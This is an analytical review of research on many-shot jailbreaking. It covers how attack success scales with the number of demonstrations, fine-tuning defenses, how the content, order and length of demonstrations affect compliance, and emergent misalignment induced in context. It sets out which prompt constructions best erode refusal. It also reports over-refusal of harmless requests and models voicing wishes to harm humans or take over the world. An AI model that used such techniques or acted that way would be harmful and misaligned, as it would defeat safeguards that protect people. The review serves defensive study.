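Taken literally, an unchanged exponent also implies that added demonstrations provide more evidence to a more heavily safety-trained model, even though the slope is the same. With α = 0.5, going from 4 to 16 demonstrations halves the NLL. If C is 8, the NLL falls from 4 to 2, and the probability of the harmful answer rises about sevenfold. If more safety training has raised C to 16, the same twelve added demonstrations cut the NLL from 8 to 4, and the probability rises about 55-fold. Wolf and colleagues' estimates point in the same direction, with text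 providing about five times as much evidence per sentence to a chat model as to its pretrained version.

Better data could show which pattern holds. Researchers would need checkpoints from one training run and a question with a one-word answer, so that style contributes little to the NLL. For each checkpoint, they would measure the NLL with no demonstrations and the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed target. Training adds shots if that number rises linearly with the starting NLL, and multiplies them if it rises at an increasing rate. Researchers could also compare how much the same few demonstrations raise the answer's probability at each checkpoint while it is still small. The simple Bayesian model predicts the same factor every time, whereas a power law with a constant exponent predicts a factor that grows with the starting NLL.

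Researchers would also have to examine each question separately, because an average over many questions can have a shape that no single question has. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) offers an example from a different attack, in which the attacker tries many altered versions of one request until one works. Across a large set of requests, the share still refused after N attempts followed a slow, drifting power law. In small subsets, the curve became exponential once the hardest request dominated it. Similarly, if each question in a many-shot attack switched abruptly from refusal to compliance at its own threshold, the average refusal rate could still fall smoothly. Fitting curves to existing averages is unlikely to help, since Arora and colleagues found that power laws, logistic curves and their own Bayesian law fitted real models about equally well.

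Safety training might multiply the number of demonstrations needed or add a fixed number, but neither pattern would show whether the demonstrations revive a behavior or teach it anew. Multiplication is compatible with revival because later demonstrations count for less in Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian formula, so doubling the log prior odds against a behavior can quadruple the demonstrations needed. A fixed increase would also fit new learning if the model picks up a rule once the demonstrations provide a fixed amount of evidence for it.

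### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had also worked on the 2024 study, got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one pass over about 4,000 examples. Many of these were many-shot attacks, each with 8 to 65 demonstrations and ending in a proper reply, either a refusal or an answer without insults. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

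In half of the attack examples, the invented conversation used made-up speaker labels instead of the model's real ones. This prepared the model for a further defense, in which the company hosting it removes the real labels from user input, so attackers have to invent their own.

After this training, the slope was close to zero on prompts of up to 48 demonstrations. On one set of harmful requests it was −0.011, so added demonstrations still made the bad answer slightly more likely. On two other sets of harmful requests and on insults it was between 0.001 and 0.010, so added demonstrations made the bad answer very slightly less likely. Two of the four test sets came from collections that the researchers had not used in training.

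The model's actual replies changed too. The table gives the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two judge models, rated appropriate. The longest prompts had 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third harmful set.

| Test set | Original model, no demonstrations | Original model, 4 | Original model, longest prompt | Original model, longest prompt with substitute labels | Fine-tuned model, longest prompt |
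|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 95% | 96% | 56% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 99% | 94% | 71% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 99% | 97% | 79% | 100% | 96% |
| Insults | 98% | 58% | 4% | 27% | 100% |

Insults took far fewer demonstrations to elicit than harmful answers, as with Claude 2.0. Substitute labels alone stopped the attack on all three harmful sets, whereas Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels helped the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to understand the unfamiliar labels, and that such labels would protect a larger model less.

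The fine-tuned model kept its general abilities fairly well. It matched the original at inferring, from up to 64 examples and no instructions, how to translate strings of ones and zeros into strings of "even" and "odd". It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. It did worse mainly in long friendly conversations, where the judges found both models' replies appropriate but preferred the original's when comparing them side by side.

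The slope flattened in Ackerman and Panickssery's study but not in the 2024 study by Anil and colleagues. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flattening to the training examples with substitute labels, and report that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested almost entirely within the range they had trained on. But if length were the whole explanation, the 2024 curves should have been flat up to about 10 demonstrations and then fallen, and Anil and colleagues describe no such pattern. The two studies also used very different models, so we can't tell from these results which difference flattened the slope.

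It is also unclear whether the protection holds against longer attacks. The researchers used a context window of 8,192 tokens. On the one harmful set with a downward slope, they project that the attack would start working again at about 256 demonstrations, which would need a window about four times as long. They suggest that training on longer attacks might fix this but haven't tested it.

### How current models fare

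Researchers were still working on defenses against many-shot jailbreaking in 2026. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, for example, proposes using a single safe demonstration. Broader tests of jailbreak resistance give a rough idea of how much has changed between Claude 2.0 and the newest models.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every leading model they tried. But the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Davies attributes the increase to the effort developers put into safeguards, since more capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

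In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, while the testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

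Of these tests, the multi-turn attack, in which an attacker works on the model over a real conversation, is the closest to a many-shot attack. A longer conversation often helps the attacker. *Proprietary problems*, Cisco's comparison of 15 recent closed models, found that single prompts succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 2.7% and 24.7%, and for Gemini 3 Pro the increase was more than 54 percentage points. Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The comparison with many-shot prompts is loose because the model's own refusals remain in view in a real conversation, while an invented transcript contains none.

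Hours, dollars and overall success rates don't measure the slope. A model could resist a 300-shot prompt because training raised the intercept, because training flattened the slope, or because a separate filter blocked the prompt before the model answered. Only the first two involve the model's weights. The strong results for some 2026 models suggest that their safeguards work well, but provide little evidence about whether the underlying behavior is gone.

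### Does a flat slope mean the behavior is gone?

In the simple Bayesian model, removing a behavior would produce a flat slope, because demonstrations of a lost behavior provide no evidence.

But the slope would also be flat if the model treated the demonstrations as irrelevant to its own conduct. A person who reads a transcript of a rude shop assistant still knows how to insult customers, but doesn't usually start doing it. Ackerman and Panickssery's training seems more likely to have taught the model something like this, because it was light and rewarded only the final, proper reply to each attack. In Arora and colleagues' toy models, light fine-tuning changed the priors but barely affected the knowledge of each process.

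An experiment in Ackerman and Panickssery's appendix supports this explanation. In some training runs, they also trained the model to predict some of the invented assistant's harmful replies, hoping this would help it distinguish the invented assistant from itself. The slopes became remarkably flat, but they dropped the method because they feared the model was learning the harmful behavior. If the slope can flatten while a model is being trained to predict harmful text, a flat slope is poor evidence that the model can no longer produce such text.

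In the 2024 study, the slope for harmless answers also fell to zero, though the model could obviously still answer harmlessly. A flat slope shows that added demonstrations no longer change the probability of an answer. This can happen because the answer is already as likely as it will get, because the model disregards the demonstrations, or because the model has lost the behavior.

Good performance on the even-and-odd task rules out a general loss of in-context learning, but the task has no character to imitate, so it doesn't show whether the model still imitates an assistant in an invented conversation. The invented-word habit would be a better test here too, as long as the invented assistant's replies contain it. If the fine-tuned model didn't pick up the habit, it would have learned to disregard such conversations in general. If it picked up the habit as quickly as the original model but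 still didn't learn to insult, its resistance would be specific to harmful behavior.

Even if the resistance is specific, the behavior could be suppressed rather than removed. Relearning speed would be a better test of removal than a flat slope. Researchers could retrain the fine-tuned model to insult people and check whether it learns any faster than a control that had the same fine-tuning but had never insulted anyone.

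## Harmful, harmless and meaningless demonstrations compared

Adding harmful demonstrations also makes the prompt longer. Under the weakened-refusal reading, only this added length matters, so harmless or even meaningless text should undermine refusal as much as harmful demonstrations do. Two studies tested this by varying the prompt's content, and their results for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, seem to contradict each other.

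### Three hypotheses about examples of compliance

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Sihui Dai and Mann Patel of the bank Capital One combined two kinds of demonstration. The assistant gives a helpful answer in both, but one kind begins with a harmful request and the other with a harmless one. They compared three hypotheses about what makes a model comply with a harmful request at the end of the prompt:

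- **Total count.** The model learns only that the assistant complies, so harmful and harmless examples are interchangeable.
- **Harmful count.** The model already answers harmless requests by default, so those examples tell it nothing. Only the number of harmful examples matters.
- **Joint count.** Both numbers matter. Harmless examples may increase compliance with the harmful request, which the paper calls amplification, or reduce it, which it calls dilution.

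The weakened-refusal reading predicts roughly the same results as the total-count hypothesis, because harmless examples lengthen the prompt just as harmful ones do. Evidence for the total-count hypothesis would have been ambiguous, since a general lesson in compliance could also explain it, but evidence against the hypothesis counts against both explanations.

Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 1,404 harmful requests from three public collections, and tried each with two random samples of demonstrations. They used the WildGuard classifier to detect refusals and counted every other reply as compliance. With no demonstrations, the compliance rate was 33.8% for Llama, 22.4% for Gemma, 15.7% for OLMo and 10.3% for GPT-OSS. These rates may overstate the danger, because a vague or useless answer also counts as compliance.

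The researchers first fixed the total number of demonstrations, at values from 4 to 128, and raised the harmful share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. This is strong evidence against the total-count hypothesis for these three models.

GPT-OSS hardly responded to either harmful or harmless demonstrations. The difference between their effects was significant at four of the six totals when the harmless demonstrations came from ordinary chats, but at none when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. The paper's claim that all four models distinguish between the two kinds is therefore too strong.

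The trend was the same for the other three models, both with these two sources and with a third, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. The rewrites kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests, and the researchers shortened them to about the same length. Differences in wording, topic or length are therefore unlikely to explain why harmful examples had more effect.

### Harmless examples can strengthen refusal

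To test the harmful-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is zero, harmless demonstrations have no effect. If it is negative, they dilute the effect of the harmful ones, and if it is positive, they amplify it. The last column below compares the fitted formula's result for 32 harmless demonstrations with its result for none.

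| Model | β₂ | Implied change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | −46% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, final version | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +12% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | +38% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after DPO | −0.011 (not significant) | −4% |

Lengthening the prompt with harmless examples made Llama and Gemma refuse more often, the opposite of what the pure weakened-refusal reading predicts. The amplification in GPT-OSS is too small to matter much, since a 12% increase in the odds would raise a compliance rate of 10.3% to only about 11.4%.

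Dilution also poses a problem for the simplest Bayesian account. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* treats benign examples as evidence against the harmful behavior:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + αN_h − βN_b

Here α and β are the average evidence from a harmful and a benign example, respectively. If the two possible behaviors are answering harmful requests and refusing them, a helpful answer to an ordinary question is equally likely under both. Then β is zero, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. For β to be positive, the harmful behavior must be broader, such as acting as an assistant that mostly helps with crime. Dai and Patel similarly suggest that harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant.

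The multimodal study reports that attacks succeed more often when a larger share of the examples is harmful. But its benign examples can be refusals, which would be evidence against the harmful behavior on any version of the account. The study therefore gives less support to the claim that ordinary helpful answers dilute the effect of harmful ones.

New learning can also explain dilution. In the simplified model that Anil and colleagues analyzed, an attention head averages over the demonstrations, so harmless examples would pull that average away from the harmful behavior. Dilution is evidence that the content of the demonstrations matters, but it doesn't show whether that content revives a behavior or teaches it.

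There is some evidence of a similar effect in newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) asked nine production models for opinions they often declined to give, such as which institution of a given kind deserved a particular criticism. When the models first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance fell in all nine, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. It fell from 29.3% to 10.8% for Claude Opus 5 and from 58.8% to 41.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

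A single short exchange hardly lengthens the prompt, so its content must have made the difference. But these requests were for opinions, not dangerous help, and a factual question may have led the models to stay factual. Jordan also found that an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance significantly in five models but raised it in two, including Opus 5.

### Preference training removed the amplification in OLMo

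The effect of harmless examples changed between OLMo's two intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, adding harmless examples increased compliance with harmful requests. After developers trained that version further with DPO, harmless examples no longer had a detectable effect. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered the overall compliance rate but left the effect of harmless examples almost unchanged.

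The fine-tuned version may have learned from the harmless examples to cooperate in general, which is how Dai and Patel interpret the result. But the longer prompt may also have weakened its refusals. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every harmless example adds both a compliant answer and more text.

Every value of β₂ therefore combines the effect of seeing harmless answers with the effect of a longer prompt. In Llama and Gemma, the harmless answers must have reduced compliance by more than any increase caused by the longer prompt. In the final OLMo model, a value near zero might mean that neither factor had an effect, or that the two effects canceled out.

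The drop from 0.092 to −0.011 is far too large to be sampling noise, so something about the DPO stage changed how OLMo responds to harmless examples. It is less clear that preference training in general has this effect. Only OLMo had public checkpoints to compare, and the DPO stage introduced new training data as well as a new method. Supervised fine-tuning on different data might have produced the same change.

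### The order of the demonstrations matters

Prompt length alone doesn't determine compliance, because the order of the demonstrations can also matter. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five different orders. All the susceptible models complied most often when the harmful examples came last, and least often when they came first or in the middle. Random and alternating orders gave intermediate results. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order made almost no difference in GPT-OSS.

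When 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if those 16 came last, but with 22% to 32% in the other orders. With no demonstrations, the rate was 22.4%, so harmful examples placed elsewhere had little effect. When 48 of the 64 were harmful, alternating them with the harmless ones worked slightly better on Gemma than putting the harmful ones last.

These results agree with the earlier finding that a single safe demonstration at the end of a prompt protects substantially, while refusals at the start protect little. They also suggest that the regression underestimates dilution, because the harmless examples in that experiment always came first, where they probably had the least influence.

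A Bayesian account would again have to give recent examples more weight to explain the order effect. But the effect also fits an account in which the model learns from the prompt and gradually forgets earlier examples.

### Copying the format without complying

Negative log-likelihoods reflect both willingness to comply and copied style. To separate the two, Dai and Patel also made every demonstrated answer begin with the same words, which were a neutral label in one version and a phrase expressing willingness to help in the other. They measured how often the model copied this opening, and measured compliance separately in prompts without it.

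With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and began 51.5% of them with the phrase expressing willingness. Its compliance rate was only 7 points higher than without demonstrations. When a quarter of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Llama copied the neutral label about as often, but its compliance rate was 10.5 points lower than without demonstrations.

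So Llama was still learning from its prompt when it refused. It readily picked up a habit from the demonstrations while resisting the harmful behavior in them. This is close to the comparison proposed earlier between insults and an invented word, except that a neutral answer label isn't a wholly new habit, because such labels are common in pretraining text.

Gemma did almost the reverse. It complied 34 to 42 percentage points more often than without demonstrations, depending on the share of demonstrations that were harmful, but it copied the neutral label at most 2.9% of the time. When it refused, it almost never copied either opening. Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides the demonstrated format, while Llama handles format and compliance separately. OLMo behaved more like Llama, but copied less often.

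The phrase expressing willingness also affected how often models complied, raising the rate by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Success rates from different models can therefore reflect quite different processes, even with the same demonstrations. Because a model may copy an agreeable opening and then refuse, a test that checks only for that opening would overestimate how often the attack works.

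### Evidence that length matters more than content

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that prompt length was the main factor in whether an attack succeeded. It tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

They first separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples by fitting 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples into prompts of the same length. Attack success tracked prompt length more closely than the number of examples. The topics of the examples mattered little, although Anil and colleagues had found that varied topics helped.

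Next, they replaced the harmful examples with other material:

| Material filling the prompt | Success compared with varied harmful examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless questions and answers | Similar or higher, and consistently higher in Llama models |
| A mixture of harmful and harmless examples | Similar or higher |
| Ordinary continuous prose | Significantly higher in Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model |
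| Meaningless text | Similar or higher in Llama models |
| One example repeated throughout | Consistently higher in Llama models |

If this pattern held in general, it would be hard to argue that many-shot jailbreaks work by demonstrating harmful behavior. Meaningless text contains no harmful assistant to imitate and no evidence that the conversation is harmful, so the revival and new-learning readings both predict that it will have little effect.

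In the Llama models, however, harmless material worked better than harmful material of equal length. This also doesn't fit the pure weakened-refusal reading, under which the two should work equally well. Content evidently affected how these models responded, and harmful content seems to have made them more resistant. Kim and colleagues mention that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, which may be why.

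With an adversarial instruction in the prompt, success typically rose with prompt length at first, fell at intermediate lengths, and rose again near the maximum. If refusal simply weakened as prompts got longer, success would not have fallen in between. The power law that Anil and colleagues found doesn't predict this drop either.

Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence for weakened refusal. In the base model, harmful examples produced more harmful answers than harmless ones did. In the tuned model, harmful examples worked less well than in the base model, and harmless ones worked better. Harmless examples weakening a refusal habit that only the tuned model has would explain this pattern. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and harmless examples may have been less effective on the base model only because they led it to continue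 with more harmless text.

### Why the studies disagree about Llama 3.1 8B

The two studies differ in several ways that could account for the conflict:

| | Dai and Patel | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | No adversarial instruction | An adversarial instruction in the main comparisons |
| Test requests | 1,404, including many that Llama answered without demonstrations | 50 that models had refused without examples |
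| Prompt length | Up to 128 demonstrations, each cut to 2,000 characters | Up to 128,000 tokens |
| Harmful answers | Written by a model with its refusals removed | Taken from public datasets |
| Measure of success | WildGuard finds no refusal | GPT-4o judges the answer harmful |

The instruction is probably the most important difference. Kim and colleagues tried three instructions with harmful examples, and the models largely resisted when the instruction was safe, except near the maximum length. All the main comparisons of content then used an instruction that already encouraged the model to misbehave. Those results show that harmless text can make such an instruction more effective, but not that harmless text alone can undo refusal. Because the instruction already encouraged compliance, harmful demonstrations may also have added little except a clearer sign of an attack.

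The choice of requests affects what each study could detect. When 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Llama complied less often than when none were, so it must have refused some requests that it would otherwise have answered. Kim and colleagues sensibly excluded such requests to make sure that every one was clearly harmful, but this meant that harmless examples could lower the success rate only slightly. The exclusion doesn't explain why harmless examples worked better than harmful ones on the remaining requests.

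Length can't be the whole explanation. The longest prompts in Dai and Patel's study held at most about 64,000 tokens, assuming roughly four characters per token, so they would not have reached the late rise that Kim's group saw near 128,000. But in the Llama models, harmless examples worked better than harmful ones at every length Kim's group tested, including lengths both studies covered.

The difference in judges probably doesn't explain the conflict. A long prompt can make a model produce irrelevant or garbled answers, which WildGuard would tend to classify as compliance and GPT-4o as harmless. If anything, that should have made longer prompts look more dangerous in Dai and Patel's study, but they found that harmless examples made Llama refuse more.

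The source of the harmful examples may matter too. Llama's developers could have trained it on public datasets like the ones Kim's group used, which would have made those examples easier for it to resist. Kim and colleagues suggest that their use of public data might explain why they found less benefit from varied topics than Anil and colleagues did.

On present evidence, the dilution result is the better guide to what harmless demonstrations do on their own in prompts of moderate length. Kim's group found that length can matter when other pressure is already present, and perhaps near the limit of the context window.

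### Other tests of long harmless prompts

Other researchers have also found that Llama 3.1 8B is sensitive to length. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that longer harmless text raised attack success on this model from 23.7% to 58.8%. In the same paper, a Mistral model refused less often when the text was longer, but attacks on it did not succeed more often.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tested 16 models on 1,543 risky requests, each paired with a document on a related subject. Adding the document lowered the share of safe responses in every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 74.2% to 13.4%. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the model had to respond safely both when the request came before the document and when it came after. If those two outcomes were independent and the document had no effect, the rate would still have fallen to about 55%,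 so the scoring doesn't explain most of the decline.

The researchers then compared relevant documents, irrelevant documents and random words of equal length for each request. Relevant documents produced the fewest safe responses in all four models tested. In the Llama models, though, the three kinds of text differed only slightly in their effect, and random words reduced safe responses nearly as much as relevant documents did. Relevance mattered more in GPT-4o and its smaller version.

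A test of document length gave a similar result. The Llama models became less safe as the documents grew longer, while the GPT models became much less safe with the first 500 words of relevant text and then changed little. Lu and colleagues used the most relevant paragraphs in the shorter versions, so the text added later was generally less relevant. This makes length a more plausible cause of the continuing decline in Llama. But the requests also covered biased opinions and sensitive topics, so the results concern safe responses more broadly, not just refusal. Some answers may also have been unsafe because the document supplied the objectionable material.

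Long prompts can affect refusal in either direction. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models acting as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with the most padding. GPT-5 refused very often, and padding didn't reduce its refusal rate over the range tested. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. With long padding, its refusal rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section.

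Grok's lower refusal rate didn't make it more successful at harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens, it scored zero even on harmless tasks, so it could no longer do the work whether or not it refused. GPT-4.1-nano's added refusals may not reflect better safety, since its performance on harmless tasks fell by half. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals. Refusal rates alone can therefore be misleading in very long prompts.

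Some newer models also refuse more as prompts grow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked questions based on false premises and found that Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at about 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5's rate reached 78.8% at 512,000. The questions weren't harmful, so these models may have declined because they couldn't find or trust the answer. Still, the result rules out a general tendency for long prompts to make models answer everything.

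*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model reliably refused openly stated harmful requests, but refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from separate pieces. Both versions also refused many more harmless requests than the original model did.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) suggests one way length could weaken safety. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation, gave less protection against jailbreaks as more harmless padding separated it from the harmful request. With enough padding, the model did worse with the safety instructions than without them. Interventions that acted on the model's internal activity at every token kept working in long prompts. If the instructions fail because the model pays less attention to distant text, that explanation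 may not apply to refusal trained into the weights.

The pure weakened-refusal reading is therefore false as a general account. Prompts of the same length have different effects depending on their content, rearranging a prompt can change compliance by 35 points, and some models refuse more when prompts get longer. It remains plausible that length makes some models less reliable and adds to the effect of harmful demonstrations or adversarial instructions. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest candidate for such a model, but it dates from 2024, and results from it may not apply to current models.

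### A test that could settle the conflict

A study could settle the disagreement by using the same requests, demonstrations and judges throughout, and varying only the instruction, the content and the length. It would need meaningless text to add length without adding examples of an assistant's behavior. The regression could then include T, the total number of tokens:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1) + β₃ log T

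In this version, β₂ would measure the effect of harmless examples beyond the length they add, and β₃ the effect of length. If weakened refusal were the only mechanism, β₃ would be positive and the other two coefficients would be near zero. Dilution would make β₂ negative, whatever the value of β₃. Kim's group saw success rise, fall and rise again, a pattern that a single coefficient could miss, so researchers should also compare the raw rates at each length.

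Researchers would run every combination with no added instruction, with a harmless instruction and with an adversarial one. If meaningless text increased compliance only with the adversarial instruction, length would be making that instruction more effective, not overcoming refusal by itself. If meaningless text increased compliance in all three conditions, the case that refusal had weakened in that model would be much stronger.

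The harmful demonstrations would also have to stay in the same position, because padding between them and the final request could reduce their influence. The test should include requests the model always refuses and requests it sometimes answers, with separate results for each. For every reply, the judges should record whether the model refused and whether it gave harmful help. A matched set of harmless tasks would show whether the model could still follow a prompt of that length.

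## Transfer to topics and tasks that were not demonstrated

In most many-shot experiments, the final request resembles the demonstrations, so the model could have learned the behavior from the prompt. The case for revival looks stronger when the behavior extends to topics or tasks that were not demonstrated. If examples about weapons get a model to help with fraud, or examples of bad financial advice change its answers about philosophy, the prompt didn't contain the new behavior, so it seems the weights must have.

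### When spreading behavior is evidence of revival

Transfer is good evidence that a many-shot jailbreak revives latent behavior when the new behavior neither appears in the prompt nor follows from a simple rule that fits the prompt. The clearest case is when the model produces facts that the prompt doesn't contain. The evidence is weak when one short rule, such as "insult whoever asks", covers both the examples and the new case.

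In a harder case, forty demonstrations might recommend reckless investments, and the model's reply to a user might then express a wish to control other people. No short rule about investments would produce that reply, so the model must have drawn on a link between the two traits that it learned in training. But the link may be knowledge about people, learned from novels and news reports in which callous characters tend to have several faults at once. A model can have this knowledge without ever having behaved callously as an assistant, and safety training doesn't normally try to remove it.

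### Demonstrations from other categories

Anil and colleagues tested transfer because attackers can't always write demonstrations on the subject they want help with. They kept the final requests in the deception category and varied the demonstrations. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked as well as it had with demonstrations of deception. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently long and varied prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak.

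Deception was a favorable case for transfer. When the researchers left each of the four categories out of the demonstrations in turn and tested the attack on it, the attack was weaker for most categories, though its success still rose with the number of demonstrations. In the HarmBench replication, demonstrations from the same category as the request also helped, especially in short prompts.

The success with varied examples fits all three readings, so the failure with discrimination examples is more informative. The model still refused deceptive requests after a long series of these harmful examples, which counts against the simplest weakened-refusal reading. The failure also shows that demonstrations of one harmful behavior don't automatically bring back everything that safety training suppressed.

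But the published comparison involves only one pair of categories, which may differ in more than topic. The paper's randomly chosen sample answers include a short essay for the discriminatory category and numbered lists of steps for the other three. The varied demonstrations may have worked partly because they included answers laid out like the deceptive ones. Testing a prompt with only examples about illegal goods would help show whether variety or resemblance mattered more.

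Recognition of a general behavior readily explains the contrast between narrow and varied demonstrations. Suppose a model has two descriptions of the assistant in the transcript. Under the broad one, the assistant answers harmful requests of every kind, and the requests come evenly from the four categories. Under the narrow one, all the requests are discriminatory. The assistant's compliance is equally probable under both, but each discriminatory request is four times as probable under the narrow description. After ten such requests and no others, the odds have shifted towards the narrow description by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, though a single request about weapons would rule it out.

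Learning a general rule from varied examples explains the contrast equally well. In the calculation, narrow examples favor a narrow conclusion whether the model already had the two descriptions or formed them while reading the prompt.

The same arithmetic makes it more surprising that the attack worked without deception examples. When requests are spread evenly over the other three categories, each is 4/3 times as probable if the transcript covers everything except deception as it is if the transcript covers deception too. Over 128 demonstrations, that would multiply the odds of the description that excludes deception by nearly ten quadrillion. Since the attack worked, either each demonstration provides far less evidence than this, or the model gave that description almost no weight to begin with. The second explanation is plausible, since few texts feature someone who will help with any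 wrongdoing except deceit.

A model that refuses many kinds of harmful request, on the other hand, may already treat them as one group, possibly because of safety training. It could then learn from varied demonstrations to answer whatever it would normally refuse, much as large models learned to reverse familiar labels. The change would extend to requests for help with deception even if the model had no surviving tendency to help deceive people. How far a behavior spreads therefore depends partly on how the model groups requests, and that grouping does not have to come from the suppressed behavior.

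Running the same narrow prompts on the base model would help test whether many-shot jailbreaks revive latent behavior. If they do, the behavior should spread as widely in the safety-trained model as it did before training. If discrimination examples also failed to make the base model help with deception, the failure in Claude 2.0 would be no evidence against revival. If they succeeded in the base model, safety training would have changed how the behavior spreads as well as how likely it is, which a lower prior alone wouldn't explain.

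### Bad advice in the prompt, unrelated questions at the end

Emergent misalignment is a more striking kind of transfer, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behavior starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first reported it in fine-tuned models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts that training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

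Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned, without changing its weights. They explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructing the model to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

In such prompts, the harmful answers usually appear as an assistant's replies, and the prompt ends where the assistant would reply next. The model therefore reads harmful text and is also prompted to continue as its author. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two influences by presenting eight harmful answers to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in two ways. The answers all gave either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. In one version, each answer followed a user's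 question as an assistant's reply. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult, without the questions.

Each prompt then ended with one of 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so garbled replies didn't count. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject.

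With financial advice, 30.6% of replies were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%, a gap of 31.6 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The rate was higher after demonstrations in all twenty sets. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each reply found similar differences in a sample of 320.

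Some of the 64 questions concerned money, health or physical danger, so the model might have been giving more of the same kind of advice as in the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 questions unrelated to these subjects, which covered topics such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. The misalignment rate was still 28.6% after financial demonstrations and 31.4% after sports demonstrations, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% after documents. However, only 21 of the 35 questions showed a difference with financial advice, and 22 with sports advice.

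### Continuing the pattern

The two prompts differed in several ways at once, so the researchers also tried intermediate versions using one set of financial advice:

| How the prompt presented the same eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| An assistant's replies to users | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
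| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| A log of an assistant's replies, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

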